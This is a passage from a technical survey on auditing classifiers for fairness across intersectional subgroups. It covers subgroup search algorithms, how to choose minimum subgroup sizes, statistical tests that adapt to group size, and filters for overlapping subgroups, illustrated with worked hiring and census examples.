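*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) reduces the search by drawing a random sample of people, 100 by default, and considering only subgroups that contain at least one of them. For each sampled person, it scores each of that person's values separately, keeps the best 50, adds another of the person's values to each, and repeats the process to build subgroups with up to three conditions. It drops subgroups that contain less than 1% of the data.

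The sample works because it is unlikely to miss a large subgroup. If a subgroup makes up a share p of the data, the chance that none of m sampled people belongs to it is about (1 − p)^m. With a sample of 100 people, that chance is 0.6% for a subgroup with 5% of the data and 37% for one with 1%. It hardly depends on the size of the dataset. An auditor interested in subgroups near the default minimum size should therefore sample several hundred people. The program can also sample only from people whom the model got wrong, which makes it more likely to reach subgroups with many errors.

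Keeping only the best 50 candidates matters most when there are many features. A person with 2,000 recorded features belongs to more than 1.3 billion subgroups with exactly three conditions. With one scoring rule, Divisi would examine about 200,000 subgroups for that person. But it can miss a subgroup with a disparity when the broader subgroups it is built from look ordinary, as AutoSlicer's priority strategy can.

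Sivaraman and colleagues compared Divisi with two exhaustive methods, one similar to Slice Finder's lattice search and one based on DivExplorer. They measured recall, the share of the exhaustive methods' top 50 subgroups that Divisi also returned. Recall generally rose with the number of sampled people and with the minimum subgroup size. Divisi took about as long as the lattice search on census data with 12 features and airline data with 22. On 211,443 reviews with 2,000 features, it was up to a hundred times faster, and the method based on DivExplorer ran out of memory. Most fairness audits have far fewer than 2,000 features, so they would gain little speed by accepting Divisi's incomplete list of subgroups.

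### Why no method is fast on every dataset

The theorem by Kearns and colleagues mentioned in the first section explains why all these methods need either shortcuts or favourable data. It concerns agnostic learning, in which a program receives examples labelled yes or no and a family of simple rules, such as conjunctions. The program must find a rule that predicts the labels nearly as well as the best rule in the family, even if no rule fits them perfectly.

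Auditing is the same problem. The labels are the classifier's decisions, and the program tries to predict them from the protected attributes alone. In the hiring example, the classifier accepts 50 of the 100 applicants but only 5 of the 20 women on temporary contracts. The rule "reject women on temporary contracts and accept everyone else" therefore predicts 60 decisions correctly, while a coin flip would get about 50. A disparity in a sizeable subgroup always gives a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance. The proof also shows the converse, that any such rule identifies a group the classifier treats differently.

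Computer scientists already had strong reasons to think that agnostic learning is hard, even for conjunctions, and auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning. So under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are datasets on which no algorithm can always find an unfair conjunction in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

This describes the worst case as the number of attributes grows. With few attributes, a program can check every group in time proportional to the number of groups. Capping the number of conditions per group also avoids the problem. Twenty yes-or-no features have about 3.5 billion combinations, but only 9,920 of them have at most three conditions. Doubling the number of features roughly squares the full count but multiplies the capped count by only about eight.

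The equivalence also means that any ordinary method for learning prediction rules can serve as an auditor, and many such methods work well on real data despite being slow or unreliable in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfair groups over 18 protected attributes in data about crime in American communities. A method like this can miss unfair groups, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

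### Exact search for the worst subgroup

Mixed-integer optimisation, a general technique for problems in which some of the choices are yes or no, can provide the missing guarantee. Němeček and colleagues applied it to subgroups in 2025. Their formulation has one yes-or-no variable for each feature value, which records whether the subgroup's definition includes that value, and one variable for each person, which records membership. Constraints ensure that a person belongs to the subgroup exactly when they meet every condition in the definition. Another constraint sets the minimum subgroup size, which was 10 people in the experiments.

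A solver then looks for the definition with the largest gap between the subgroup's share of accepted people and its share of rejected people. In the hiring example, women on temporary contracts are 5 of the 50 accepted applicants (10%) and 15 of the 50 rejected ones (30%), so the gap is 20 percentage points. The solver fixes some of the choices, calculates an upper limit on the gap they allow, and skips every definition with those choices if the limit is below the best gap found so far. SliceLine uses its upper bounds in a similar way.

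In the 2025 experiments, which included the Hawaii and Maine data described earlier, the solver nearly always took no more than ten minutes to find the largest gap and prove it was the largest. The 13 exceptions were all on three datasets that had both many attributes and many records.

In 2026, Němeček and colleagues proved that this search finds the same subgroup as a search for the largest weighted disparity, the measure that Kearns and colleagues use. The two numbers differ only by a constant:

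gap = (subgroup's share × disparity) / (share accepted × share rejected)

For the women on temporary contracts, this is (0.20 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.20, as before. An auditor who has set a limit on the weighted disparity can therefore find out with a single search whether any subgroup exceeds it.

The 2026 paper also compared the solver with GerryFair, the software based on the learning approach of Kearns and colleagues. Both searched for groups defined by weighted sums of attributes in data from five census tasks, using recorded outcomes in place of a classifier's decisions. The solver consistently found groups with notably more unfairness, although it could not prove within the time limit that they were the worst. GerryFair could therefore miss a worse group and pass a classifier as fair. For groups defined by conjunctions, the solver did prove that the ones it found were the worst.

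The guarantee covers only the measure that the solver maximises. A subgroup with 2% of the population and a disparity of 50 points has a weighted disparity of 1 point, so it ranks below a subgroup with 40% of the population and a disparity of 3 points, whose weighted disparity is 1.2 points. The solver also returns only one subgroup. An auditor looking for small groups with severe disparities would have to change the objective, or list every subgroup above a minimum size and sort the results.

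## Why require a minimum size, and how large should it be?

If a program lists every subgroup and sorts the list by disparity, tiny subgroups will usually come first, even when the classifier treats everyone alike. The cause is sampling error. The people in the table are only a sample of those the classifier will judge, so a subgroup's measured rate differs from its true rate by chance. For a subgroup of n people with a true rate of p, the approximate 95% margin is

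margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 19 samples in 20 give a rate within this distance of the true one. For a true error rate of 10%, the margins are:

| People in subgroup | Margin (percentage points) | Usual range of measured error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11 | 0% to 21% |
| 100 | 6 | 4% to 16% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 8% to 12% |

Suppose an audit covers 100 subgroups of 30 people and 100 subgroups of 1,000, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. About seven of the small subgroups will have an observed error rate of 20% or more, and about four will have no errors. None of the large ones will come close to either figure. Small subgroups will therefore fill both ends of a ranking by error rate.

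In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited risk models for 16 diseases on simulated patients. They compared error rates across 15 single characteristics and three crossings of two characteristics. All three crossings had larger gaps than any single characteristic, but some of their subgroups were very small. When they crossed race with type of insurance, the smallest subgroup had on average three patients with the disease. With three such patients, the share that a model correctly identifies can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

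Sampling error can do further harm if developers try to remove disparities that don't exist. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tested this on German credit data, with 500 training records and 32 subgroups of about 16 people each. Almost none of the disparities were statistically significant. When the training method penalised all of them anyway, the model's log loss (a measure of error in its predicted probabilities) rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as predicting 50% for everyone.

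### Counting the right people

The n in the formula is the metric's denominator, which may be much smaller than the subgroup. A subgroup of 200 applicants might include only 40 whom the classifier should reject, and the subgroup's false positive rate depends only on those 40. If the true rate is 10%, the margin is 9 percentage points, compared with 4 if n were 200.

In the hiring example from the first section, the women on temporary contracts had half the overall false positive rate, but only eight of them were unqualified. If the classifier had accepted two of those eight instead of one, the disparity would have almost vanished.

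The gap between the two counts can be large in real data. In a Taiwanese credit dataset used in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the average subgroup had about 53 training records, but only 12 of those had the positive outcome that the paper's main metric requires.

An auditor should therefore apply the minimum to each metric's denominator, so a subgroup may be large enough to compare selection rates but too small to compare false positive rates. The number of qualified or unqualified people in a subgroup doesn't depend on the classifier, so the auditor can still apply this filter without looking at its decisions. An exception is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. Its denominator is the number accepted, so a subgroup can be excluded from the audit because the classifier accepts very few of its members.

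### Fixed counts and shares of the data

The simplest rule is a fixed count. Němeček and colleagues required 10 people, SliceLine's default is at least 32, and *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required 100, which left many combinations in the Adult census data without a result. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* offers some evidence for a minimum of 50. It resampled its datasets 300 times and found that estimates for subgroups with fewer than 50 training records varied too much to be useful. However, it measures differences between whole distributions, which take more data to estimate than a single rate.

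A fixed minimum count does not adjust for the size of the disparity the auditor is looking for. Thirty people are enough to reveal a gap of 50 percentage points but not a gap of 5 points.

A minimum set as a share of the data can be too low for small datasets and too high for large ones. One per cent of 1,000 records is 10 people, which is too few for almost any purpose, but 1% of a million is 10,000, so the same rule would discard subgroups with thousands of members. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, set a separate share for each of four datasets when they trained fairer models. They chose 20% for a Dutch census dataset and 0.1% for data on American communities, which would be about 12,000 people and 2 communities in the full datasets. A uniform limit of 1% would have suited the communities data badly, because 1,175 of its 1,180 non-empty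 full cells held no more than 1% of the records.

Kim and colleagues picked the shares that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data. This is reasonable when training a model, but an auditor who chose the limit by looking at the disparities could exclude a subgroup with an inconvenient disparity.

The minimum should be a share of the population if the auditor only cares about subgroups that make up at least a certain share, but a count of records is better if the concern is sampling error. An auditor can also use both. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* sets some limits as shares but never goes below 50 records.

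### Working back from the smallest disparity that matters

The auditor can also decide how small a disparity the audit must be able to detect, and calculate the size from that. Roy and colleagues give a formula for the minimum detectable disparity:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is a typical value of the metric and n is the number of people in the denominator of each of the two groups compared. The 1.96 corresponds to a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no disparity. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real disparity of size d. Solving for n gives

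n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 2.8² / d²

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a 10-point disparity in false positive rates, and these rates are around 30%. Then n = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 330 unqualified applicants in each group. If the auditor compares a subgroup with everyone else, the second group is usually so large that its sampling error is negligible. The factor of 2 then drops out, and 165 unqualified applicants in the subgroup are enough. If one applicant in five is unqualified, the subgroup needs 825 members.

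| Smallest disparity to detect | Denominator, two equally small groups | Denominator, subgroup against a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 83 | 42 |
| 10 points | 330 | 165 |
| 5 points | 1,319 | 660 |

Halving the disparity quadruples the required size. An audit that tests many subgroups needs a stricter threshold for each, which raises these numbers further.

The formula is only a rough guide for planning. In the simulated data, 12 of the 15 single characteristics had gaps below their own minimum detectable disparity, yet ten of those 12 were statistically significant in at least 11 of the 16 diseases. This is partly because the formula treats both groups as if they were the size of the smaller one, and partly because a disparity somewhat below d still has a fair chance of reaching significance.

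Even so, the calculation helped explain which gaps were significant. The gap for food security was smaller than the gap for race (19 points against 27), but it was significant for all 16 diseases, while the race gap was significant for only 11. Race divided the patients into five groups, and the smallest had about nine patients with the disease. Across the 15 characteristics, the ranking by gap had a correlation of 0.56 with the ranking by number of significant results. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable disparity.

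This rule seems the best of the three when there is enough data, because it makes the auditor state what the audit could miss. But with only a few hundred records, it may exclude nearly every subgroup.

### Tests that adapt to the size of the subgroup

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that requires a larger disparity when the subgroup is smaller. The test compares the subgroup's selection rate with everyone else's, using the numbers of people accepted and rejected in each group.

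If all four counts are at least 30, the test calculates a conventional 95% interval:

disparity ± 1.96 × √(p_S × (1 − p_S) / n_S + p_R × (1 − p_R) / n_R)

S stands for the subgroup and R for the rest. If the interval doesn't contain zero, the test reports a violation.

This formula can badly understate the uncertainty for small subgroups. If the classifier rejects every member, p_S is 0 and the first term disappears, as if the subgroup's true rate were known exactly. For one subgroup in the Adult data, two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other", the formula gave an interval from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is far too narrow for two people. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, gave the same interval.

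If any of the four counts is below 30, the test therefore uses a Bayesian method:

1. Add 1 to each count. This represents a "flat prior", a starting assumption that favours no particular set of probabilities.

2. Draw many random sets of the four probabilities, with sets that fit the counts better coming up more often.

3. Calculate the disparity for each set.

4. Take the middle 95% of these disparities as the interval, and report a violation if it doesn't contain zero.

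For the two girls, the Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points, so the test found no violation. For a subgroup of 1,522 black people, the two methods gave nearly identical intervals of −13.0 to −9.7 and −12.7 to −9.7 points.

The exact point at which the test switches methods hardly matters. Ferrara and colleagues tried switching points from 10 to 1,000 on the Adult data, and the total number of violations stayed between 1,096 and 1,098. The prior matters more for very small subgroups. When they based it on the training data, the upper end of the interval for the two girls fell from +48.8 points to between 0 and +3.7.

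A test of this kind can keep subgroups that a fixed minimum size would discard. In the hiring example, a minimum of 30 people would remove the 20 women on temporary contracts from the audit, but the Bayesian test would report a violation.

### When no result can be conclusive

Some subgroups are so small that even rejecting every member would not establish a violation. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if the classifier rejects half of the population, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 9 rejections for a violation. If it rejects 90%, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected.

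The boundary follows from a short formula if the rest of the population is large enough for its rejection rate, r, to be treated as known. When the classifier rejects all n members of a subgroup, the Bayesian interval excludes zero only if

r^(n + 1) < 0.025

| Rejection rate in the rest of the population | Smallest subgroup for which total rejection is conclusive |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 35 |
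| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

This is a serious limitation for hiring, where a tool may shortlist only one applicant in a hundred. Such a tool could reject all of 300 disabled applicants, and the selection rates alone would still not be conclusive evidence of bias.

In large subgroups, by contrast, even a trivial disparity can be statistically significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, therefore measures the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The excess is 9.7 points for the 1,522 black people, using the conventional interval above, and 0 for the two girls, using the Bayesian one. Ranking subgroups by excess instead of disparity would stop most of the tiny ones from rising to the top.

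### Multiplying the disparity by the group's share

Kearns and colleagues set a limit, γ, on the weighted disparity described earlier (disparity times population share) instead of setting a minimum size. For false positive rates, the weight is the share of the population that is both in the group and unqualified, so it reflects the number of people over whom the group's rate is calculated.

Multiplying disparity by group size gives 0.3 points both for a 30-point disparity in a group with 1% of the population and for a 1-point disparity in a group with 30%. In a population of 100,000, each group has 300 more rejected applicants than it would have at the overall rate. The product thus measures how many people a disparity affects. It gives no extra weight to harm concentrated in a small group, even though those 300 applicants are 30% of the small group and 1% of the large one.

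The method solves the ranking problem by multiplying each subgroup's disparity by its share of the table. In a table of 10,000 people, a subgroup of 30 has a share of 0.3%, which reduces its 11-point margin of error to 0.03 points. A subgroup of 1,000 has a share of 10%, so its 2-point margin becomes 0.2 points. This prevents small subgroups from dominating the list, even when their disparities are real.

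A classifier can pass the audit while rejecting every member of a minority group. Suppose that γ is 1 percentage point and the classifier accepts half of all applicants. The largest possible shortfall for any group is then 50 points, so the classifier could reject everyone in a group containing up to 2% of the population and still pass. If it accepts only 10% of applicants, the largest shortfall is 10 points, and it could reject everyone in a group containing up to 10% of the population.

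Kearns and colleagues say that an audit must be able to ignore small groups because it can't estimate their rates reliably. This justifies ignoring groups with few records, but a small share of a large dataset can still contain many records. In a dataset of ten million people, a 1% group has 100,000 members, and an auditor could measure its selection rate to within about a third of a percentage point. The weighted score would still give that group little weight.

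Weighting also doesn't separate real disparities from chance ones very well. Ferrara and colleagues plotted the weighted scores of subgroups in the COMPAS and Adult data and found that no single cutoff separated the significant disparities from the others. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* includes a simulation with two subgroups, one with 8% of the population that really differed from the rest and one with 15% that did not. With a sample of 30 people from the first subgroup and proportionally more from the second, the weighted score ranked the second above the first more than 20% of the time.

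### The people whom a size limit leaves out

The main objection to any minimum size is that it hides the people most at risk of being overlooked. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, divided the Adult data into full cells and found that 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer people, compared with 9% of white people. Only 25% of non-white people were in cells of at least 100, compared with 75% of white people. A size limit set without regard to race can therefore affect races very differently.

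An audit that also uses broader combinations will still count people in cells below the minimum size, for example among all women or all temporary workers, but it won't detect treatment specific to their cell. A size limit could also reward an organisation for recording few members of a minority. Some official rules include such a limit. For example, New York City's rules for hiring audits let auditors leave out very small categories.

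*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* treats small groups as a moral problem as well as a statistical one. It proposes testing hypotheses instead of comparing point estimates, and asking whether a system performs well enough for each group instead of equally well for all. This standard makes it easier to decide who should bear the uncertainty. Most auditors assume a system treats a group fairly until the data show otherwise, which works against groups with little data. A regulator could instead require evidence that the system meets the standard for each group, so that missing data would count against the system.

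### Collecting more data

The most direct way to answer the objection is to gather more records, but random sampling is slow. If a subgroup makes up 0.3% of applicants and the audit needs 825 of its members, as calculated above, the auditor has to sample about 275,000 applicants. Deliberately recruiting more people from the subgroup is far more efficient. If the auditor can query the model freely, inventing cases may be enough, as An and colleagues did with fictitious résumés. Such tests only show how the model treats the invented cases, which may not resemble real applicants.

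*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* generates synthetic records from the available data. In the Adult experiment, this gave more accurate estimates of the model's performance on crossed subgroups than the real test data alone. The method is useful where the generator has learned enough about a subgroup from similar people. It can't reveal patterns specific to people who barely appear in the original data.

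### Borrowing strength from related subgroups

A statistician can also estimate a small subgroup's rate partly from larger subgroups that resemble it. O'Neill and Costello give the simplest version of this idea, which estimates the rate for K cases among N people as (K + 1) / (N + 2). If the classifier accepts none of 3 people, the estimated selection rate is 20%. If it accepts none of 100, the estimate is about 1%. The formula pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%, an arbitrary target.

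Bayesian pooling uses a better target. As O'Neill and Costello describe, Foulds and colleagues developed a model in 2020 that lets small groups draw information from related ones. A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose that the classifier rejects all four disabled women on temporary contracts, and that the selection rate for all women on temporary contracts is 25%. If the auditor gives the broader group's rate the weight of ten people, the estimate for the four women is

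(0 + 10 × 0.25) / (4 + 10) = 18%

With 400 women and no acceptances, the same formula would give 0.6%, because the subgroup's own data would outweigh the prior.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead fits one statistical model to all the subgroups at once. Such a model might estimate separate effects for sex, age band and type of contract from the whole dataset, and add them to predict the rate for young women on temporary contracts. On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, the paper's method was considerably more accurate than measuring each subgroup separately, especially for small subgroups. It also provides confidence intervals.

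Both methods assume that a small subgroup resembles related subgroups, which may be false in the cases that crossing features is meant to uncover. If a classifier accepts only black men and white women, a model that adds separate effects for race and sex will predict a selection rate of 50% for all four combinations. The structured regression paper uses goodness-of-fit tests to check the assumed structure against the data. These tests can reveal the problem when the four groups are large, but they have little power when the groups are small. Pooled estimates can therefore help auditors decide where to look next, but they are weak evidence that a small subgroup is treated fairly.

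### Listing what the audit didn't examine

The easiest way to handle subgroups below the minimum size is to report them as unexamined. Roy and colleagues flag these groups instead of testing them, and stress that a missing result is not evidence of fairness. They make the same point about larger groups that lack enough data. In their simulation, the gap between age groups was 11 points and wasn't significant for any disease, but the minimum detectable disparity was 33 points. The audit therefore couldn't determine whether the models treated age groups equally.

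An auditor who has used support pruning doesn't need to list every excluded combination. In the invented example of 100 applicants with three features, 11 of the 26 subgroups had fewer than 20 people. Six entries are enough to cover them, because the other five excluded subgroups are refinements of those six:

| Excluded subgroup | People |
|---|---|
| Men on temporary contracts | 10 |
| Women under 30 | 18 |
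| Under 30 on temporary contracts | 19 |
| 30 and over on temporary contracts | 11 |
| Women aged 30 and over on permanent contracts | 19 |
| Men under 30 on permanent contracts | 15 |

A list like this shows where an audit that found no problems still has gaps, and where more data would help most. It doesn't protect anyone from unfair treatment, but there seems to be little reason to leave it out.

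### Searching at every support threshold

Using a single minimum size doesn't show how much the results depend on that choice. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* instead looks for the most unusual subgroup at each possible minimum size. It assumes that the population consists of "atoms", groups within which everyone has the same distribution of outcomes, and proves that the most unusual subgroup at any minimum size can be built from whole atoms plus part of at most one other.

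Suppose that a classifier accepts 50% of applicants overall. It accepts 10% of those in atom A, which has 5% of the population, and 25% of those in atom B, which has 10%. All other atoms have higher selection rates. The subgroups with the lowest selection rates are then:

| Minimum share of population | Subgroup with the lowest rate | Selection rate | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | 10% | −40 points |
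| 10% | A and half of B | 17.5% | −32.5 points |
| 15% | A and B | 20% | −30 points |

In practice nobody knows the atoms, so the method, called AtomSD, estimates them with a decision tree. It then adds and removes atoms one at a time until the result stops improving. This doesn't guarantee the best subgroup, because choosing the right atoms is computationally hard. On 19 datasets with five minimum sizes from 50 to 300 records, AtomSD found the most unusual subgroup in 78 of 95 comparisons with four other methods. The other methods often returned nothing large enough, because each had a built-in trade-off between size and deviation.

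The results also show that the effect of the minimum size varies by dataset. On a dataset about concrete, the deviation of AtomSD's subgroup fell by about 80% when the minimum rose from 50 to 300 records, but on Californian house prices it didn't change between 50 and 200. An auditor who tried only one minimum wouldn't know how much it affected the result.

These experiments all predicted numbers such as prices, not unfair decisions, and AtomSD's subgroups can be unions that are hard to describe. But the idea is easy to apply to ordinary crossed subgroups. An auditor who has already listed every subgroup above a low minimum, such as 30 people in the denominator, can report the largest disparity among subgroups of at least 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 people. This takes almost no extra computation and makes the result less dependent on one cut-off. The auditor still has to choose the lowest minimum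 and test whether disparities in the smallest subgroups could be due to chance.

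## Why limit overlap, and how is it measured?

Crossing features produces many subgroups that contain almost the same people. Some of these subgroups are nested. For example, if hardly anyone in a subgroup has capital gains, adding the condition "no capital gains" creates a new subgroup with nearly the same members. Others come from correlated features. In census data, "married" and "husband" are values of different features, but almost every husband is also in the "married" subgroup.

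Near-duplicate subgroups have similar rates, so they appear next to each other in a list sorted by disparity. Pastor and colleagues searched data on 21,791 American law students for subgroups with unusual first-year grades. The three subgroups furthest above the average were white students with high entrance-test scores and high college grades, the women among those students, and the men among them. All three were about 0.4 above the average on a normalised scale, so the three entries amount to one finding.

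Longer lists can be just as repetitive. van Leeuwen and Knobbe (2012), in *Diverse subgroup set discovery*, give an example in which the top 100 subgroups covered almost exactly the same records. They measured the repetition with joint entropy, the amount of information gained about a record by learning which subgroups contain it. One subgroup can supply at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The 100 subgroups together supplied 1.573 bits, less than two well-chosen subgroups could. An auditor with such a list might report a hundred disparities when there were one or two, and would miss an unrelated disparity in 101st place.

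Near-duplicates can also distort the search itself if the program keeps only the best few candidates at each level. In van Leeuwen and Knobbe's example about car accidents, the program keeps four. Versions of "somebody died" or "somebody was hurt" take all four places, and "night" comes fifth. The program therefore never combines "night" with any other condition, and filtering afterwards can't recover the subgroups it missed. An exhaustive search with a minimum support avoids this, but its output still needs filtering.

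### Jaccard overlap and containment

There are two common ways to measure overlap:

Jaccard overlap = people in both subgroups / people in either subgroup

containment = people in both subgroups / people in the smaller subgroup

Jaccard overlap and containment both range from 0 (no shared members) to 1. Jaccard overlap is 1 only when the two subgroups are identical, but containment is also 1 when one subgroup is entirely inside the other.

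The census results that Chung and colleagues obtained with Slice Finder show the difference. Three of the top five subgroups were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406). Assuming that the data record every husband and wife as married, the overlaps are:

| Pair | In both | In either | Jaccard overlap | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people and husbands | 12,463 | 14,065 | 0.89 | 1 |
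| Married people and wives | 1,406 | 14,065 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Husbands and wives | 0 | 13,869 | 0 | 0 |

If the program has already kept "married", a Jaccard limit of 0.5 removes "husband" but not "wife". A containment limit removes both.

Jaccard overlap is good at detecting two descriptions of the same people. But it can never exceed the smaller subgroup's size divided by the larger one's, so a subgroup less than half the size of another always passes a limit of 0.5, even when it lies entirely inside the other. Containment detects nesting at any size, so a containment limit prevents the final list from including both a subgroup and one of its refinements.

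The limit should be high enough to allow the overlap expected between subgroups from unrelated features. If half of all applicants are women and sex is unrelated to type of contract, about half of the temporary workers will be women, which gives a containment of 0.5. In general, the containment of two unrelated subgroups is roughly the larger one's share of the population. Two unrelated subgroups that each cover half the population have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33, so they would count as duplicates under a limit of 0.3.

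As with the minimum size, the auditor has to measure overlap among the people used to calculate the metric. Two subgroups might share only a fifth of their members but most of their unqualified members. Their false positive rates would then depend on mostly the same people.

### Greedy selection

The simplest filter works through the candidates in order and never reconsiders a choice, which is why computer scientists call it greedy:

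1. Rank the candidate subgroups, for example by size.

2. Keep the first.

3. Measure the overlap between the next candidate and every subgroup already kept. Keep the candidate only if all of these overlaps are below the limit.

4. Repeat step 3 until there are no candidates left or the list is long enough.

Any two subgroups on the final list overlap by less than the limit, but which subgroups make the list depends on how they are ranked. In an invented example, a classifier accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants, and four subgroups meet the minimum size. The last column shows each subgroup's disparity multiplied by its share of applicants, a weighting that Kearns and colleagues use.

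| Subgroup | People | Selection rate | Disparity (points) | Weighted disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary contract | 300 | 40% | −10 | −3.0 |
| Part-time | 200 | 38% | −12 | −2.4 |
| Women on temporary contracts | 180 | 30% | −20 | −3.6 |
| Women under 30 on temporary contracts | 100 | 15% | −35 | −3.5 |

A fifth of each temporary-contract subgroup works part-time, so "part-time" always passes a limit of 0.5. The Jaccard overlap of "women on temporary contracts" is 0.60 with all temporary workers and 0.56 with the women under 30. The overlap between all temporary workers and the women under 30 is only 0.33. Greedy selection then keeps these subgroups, in this order:

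| Ranking | Jaccard limit of 0.5 | Containment limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Temporary contract; part-time; women under 30 on temporary contracts | Temporary contract; part-time |
| Disparity | Women under 30 on temporary contracts; part-time; temporary contract | Women under 30 on temporary contracts; part-time |
| Weighted disparity | Women on temporary contracts; part-time | Women on temporary contracts; part-time |

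With a Jaccard limit, ranking by size and ranking by disparity happen to keep the same three subgroups. Ranking by weighted disparity puts "women on temporary contracts" first, and the limit then excludes both the broader and the narrower subgroup because they overlap too much with it.

The choice between ranking by size and ranking by disparity matters more with a containment limit. Ranking by size keeps "temporary contract" and drops the women under 30. But the other 200 temporary workers have a selection rate of 52.5%, slightly above average, so the audit would flag the type of contract when the problem affects only young women. Ranking by disparity identifies the affected group in this case. In real data, however, it also puts small subgroups with chance disparities near the top, and the limit can then remove larger, more reliable subgroups.

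Ranking by size also lets the auditor finalise the list before looking at the classifier's decisions. It favours short descriptions too, because adding a condition never makes a subgroup larger. If the extra condition excludes nobody, the two versions tie, and the auditor needs a rule for choosing between them. One sensible rule, used in the bachelor's thesis *Optimizing SubDisc Subgroup Quality* (van der Steeg, 2026), is to drop the subgroup with the extra conditions when two subgroups cover the same records.

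### Comparing a subgroup with its broader versions

Some tools remove near-duplicates without measuring overlap. Slice Finder skips refinements of any subgroup it has already reported, so it never lists both "married" and "married with no capital gains". It can still list subgroups that overlap because their features are correlated. Married people, husbands and wives all reached the top five because "husband" and "wife" are not defined as "married" with a condition added.

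Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, use a similar rule in DivExplorer but take the size of the disparity into account. The program drops a subgroup unless its disparity is clearly larger than those of its broader versions, with a margin that the user sets. On the Adult census data, a margin of 0.05 (5 percentage points) cut the number of subgroups from 4,534 to 40. These were the top three for false positive rate before and after:

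| | Subgroup | Share of records | Disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | White married professionals with no capital gains | 5% | 46.9 |
| Before | Married professionals with no capital gains or losses | 5% | 46.2 |
| Before | White married professionals with no capital losses | 6% | 45.8 |
| After | Married professionals | 7% | 43.4 |
| After | Professionals who are husbands | 6% | 42.3 |
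| After | Married people with bachelor's degrees | 9% | 41.3 |

The new list is shorter and easier to read, and the top disparity fell by only 3.5 points. But the top two entries are still near-duplicates, with a Jaccard overlap of very roughly 0.86 if all the husbands count as married. An auditor could fix this by running greedy selection on the remaining 40 subgroups.

*Subgroup Discovery*, Atzmueller's 2015 review of the field, describes a stricter test of whether a subgroup is redundant. Applied to rejections, the test drops a subgroup only if a broader one contains all its rejected members and no accepted people from outside it. This means the broader subgroup's rejection rate is at least as high, so the test never hides people who fare worse. However, one accepted person who is in the broader subgroup but not the narrower one makes the test fail, so it probably removes few near-duplicates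 in real data. Atzmueller also mentions a relaxed version that allows some exceptions.

### Discounting overlap instead of forbidding it

A fixed limit treats overlaps of 0.49 and 0.51 very differently. Van Leeuwen and Knobbe's method, diverse subgroup set discovery, avoids this by reducing a candidate's score in proportion to how much it repeats. One version uses this formula:

adjusted score = original score × average of α^c over the subgroup's members

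Here c is the number of kept subgroups that already contain the person, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A person in no kept subgroup counts fully. With α = 0.5, a person in one kept subgroup counts half, and a person in two counts a quarter. After each choice, the program recalculates the scores and picks the subgroup with the highest one.

In the hiring example, using the size of the weighted disparity as the original score, the program first picks "women on temporary contracts" (3.6). The others then score as follows:

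| Subgroup | Original score | Members already covered | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 2.4 | 36 of 200 | 2.18 |
| Temporary contract | 3.0 | 180 of 300 | 2.10 |
| Women under 30 on temporary contracts | 3.5 | 100 of 100 | 1.75 |

"Part-time" moves from last place to second because it describes a mostly separate problem. The other two subgroups remain available and would come next in a longer list.

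Van Leeuwen and Knobbe also apply the discount at each level of the search, which addresses the problem in the car-accident example. In their experiments, selecting for diversity helped more as tasks became more complex. The auditor still has to choose α, and the choice can matter a lot. Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen (2013) found in *Discovering Skylines of Subgroup Sets* that different trade-offs between quality and diversity gave clearly different sets of subgroups.

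More recent work defines similarity in other ways. Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics*, study the time until an event, such as death or finding a job. Their program learns subgroups one at a time and favors those whose outcomes differ from the outcomes of earlier subgroups. This is a poor fit for a fairness audit. If a classifier rejects 70% of disabled applicants and 70% of an unrelated group of part-time workers, an auditor would want to report both.

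The same paper uses Jaccard overlap to shorten a single description. The program removes whichever condition changes the membership least, and repeats this until the overlap falls to a set minimum. This could reduce "white married professionals with no capital gains" to "married professionals" if the auditor accepted an overlap of about 0.7. Unlike DivExplorer's pruning, this procedure depends only on who is in the subgroup, so it could remove a condition that has a large effect on the disparity.

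### Forbidding all overlap with a decision tree

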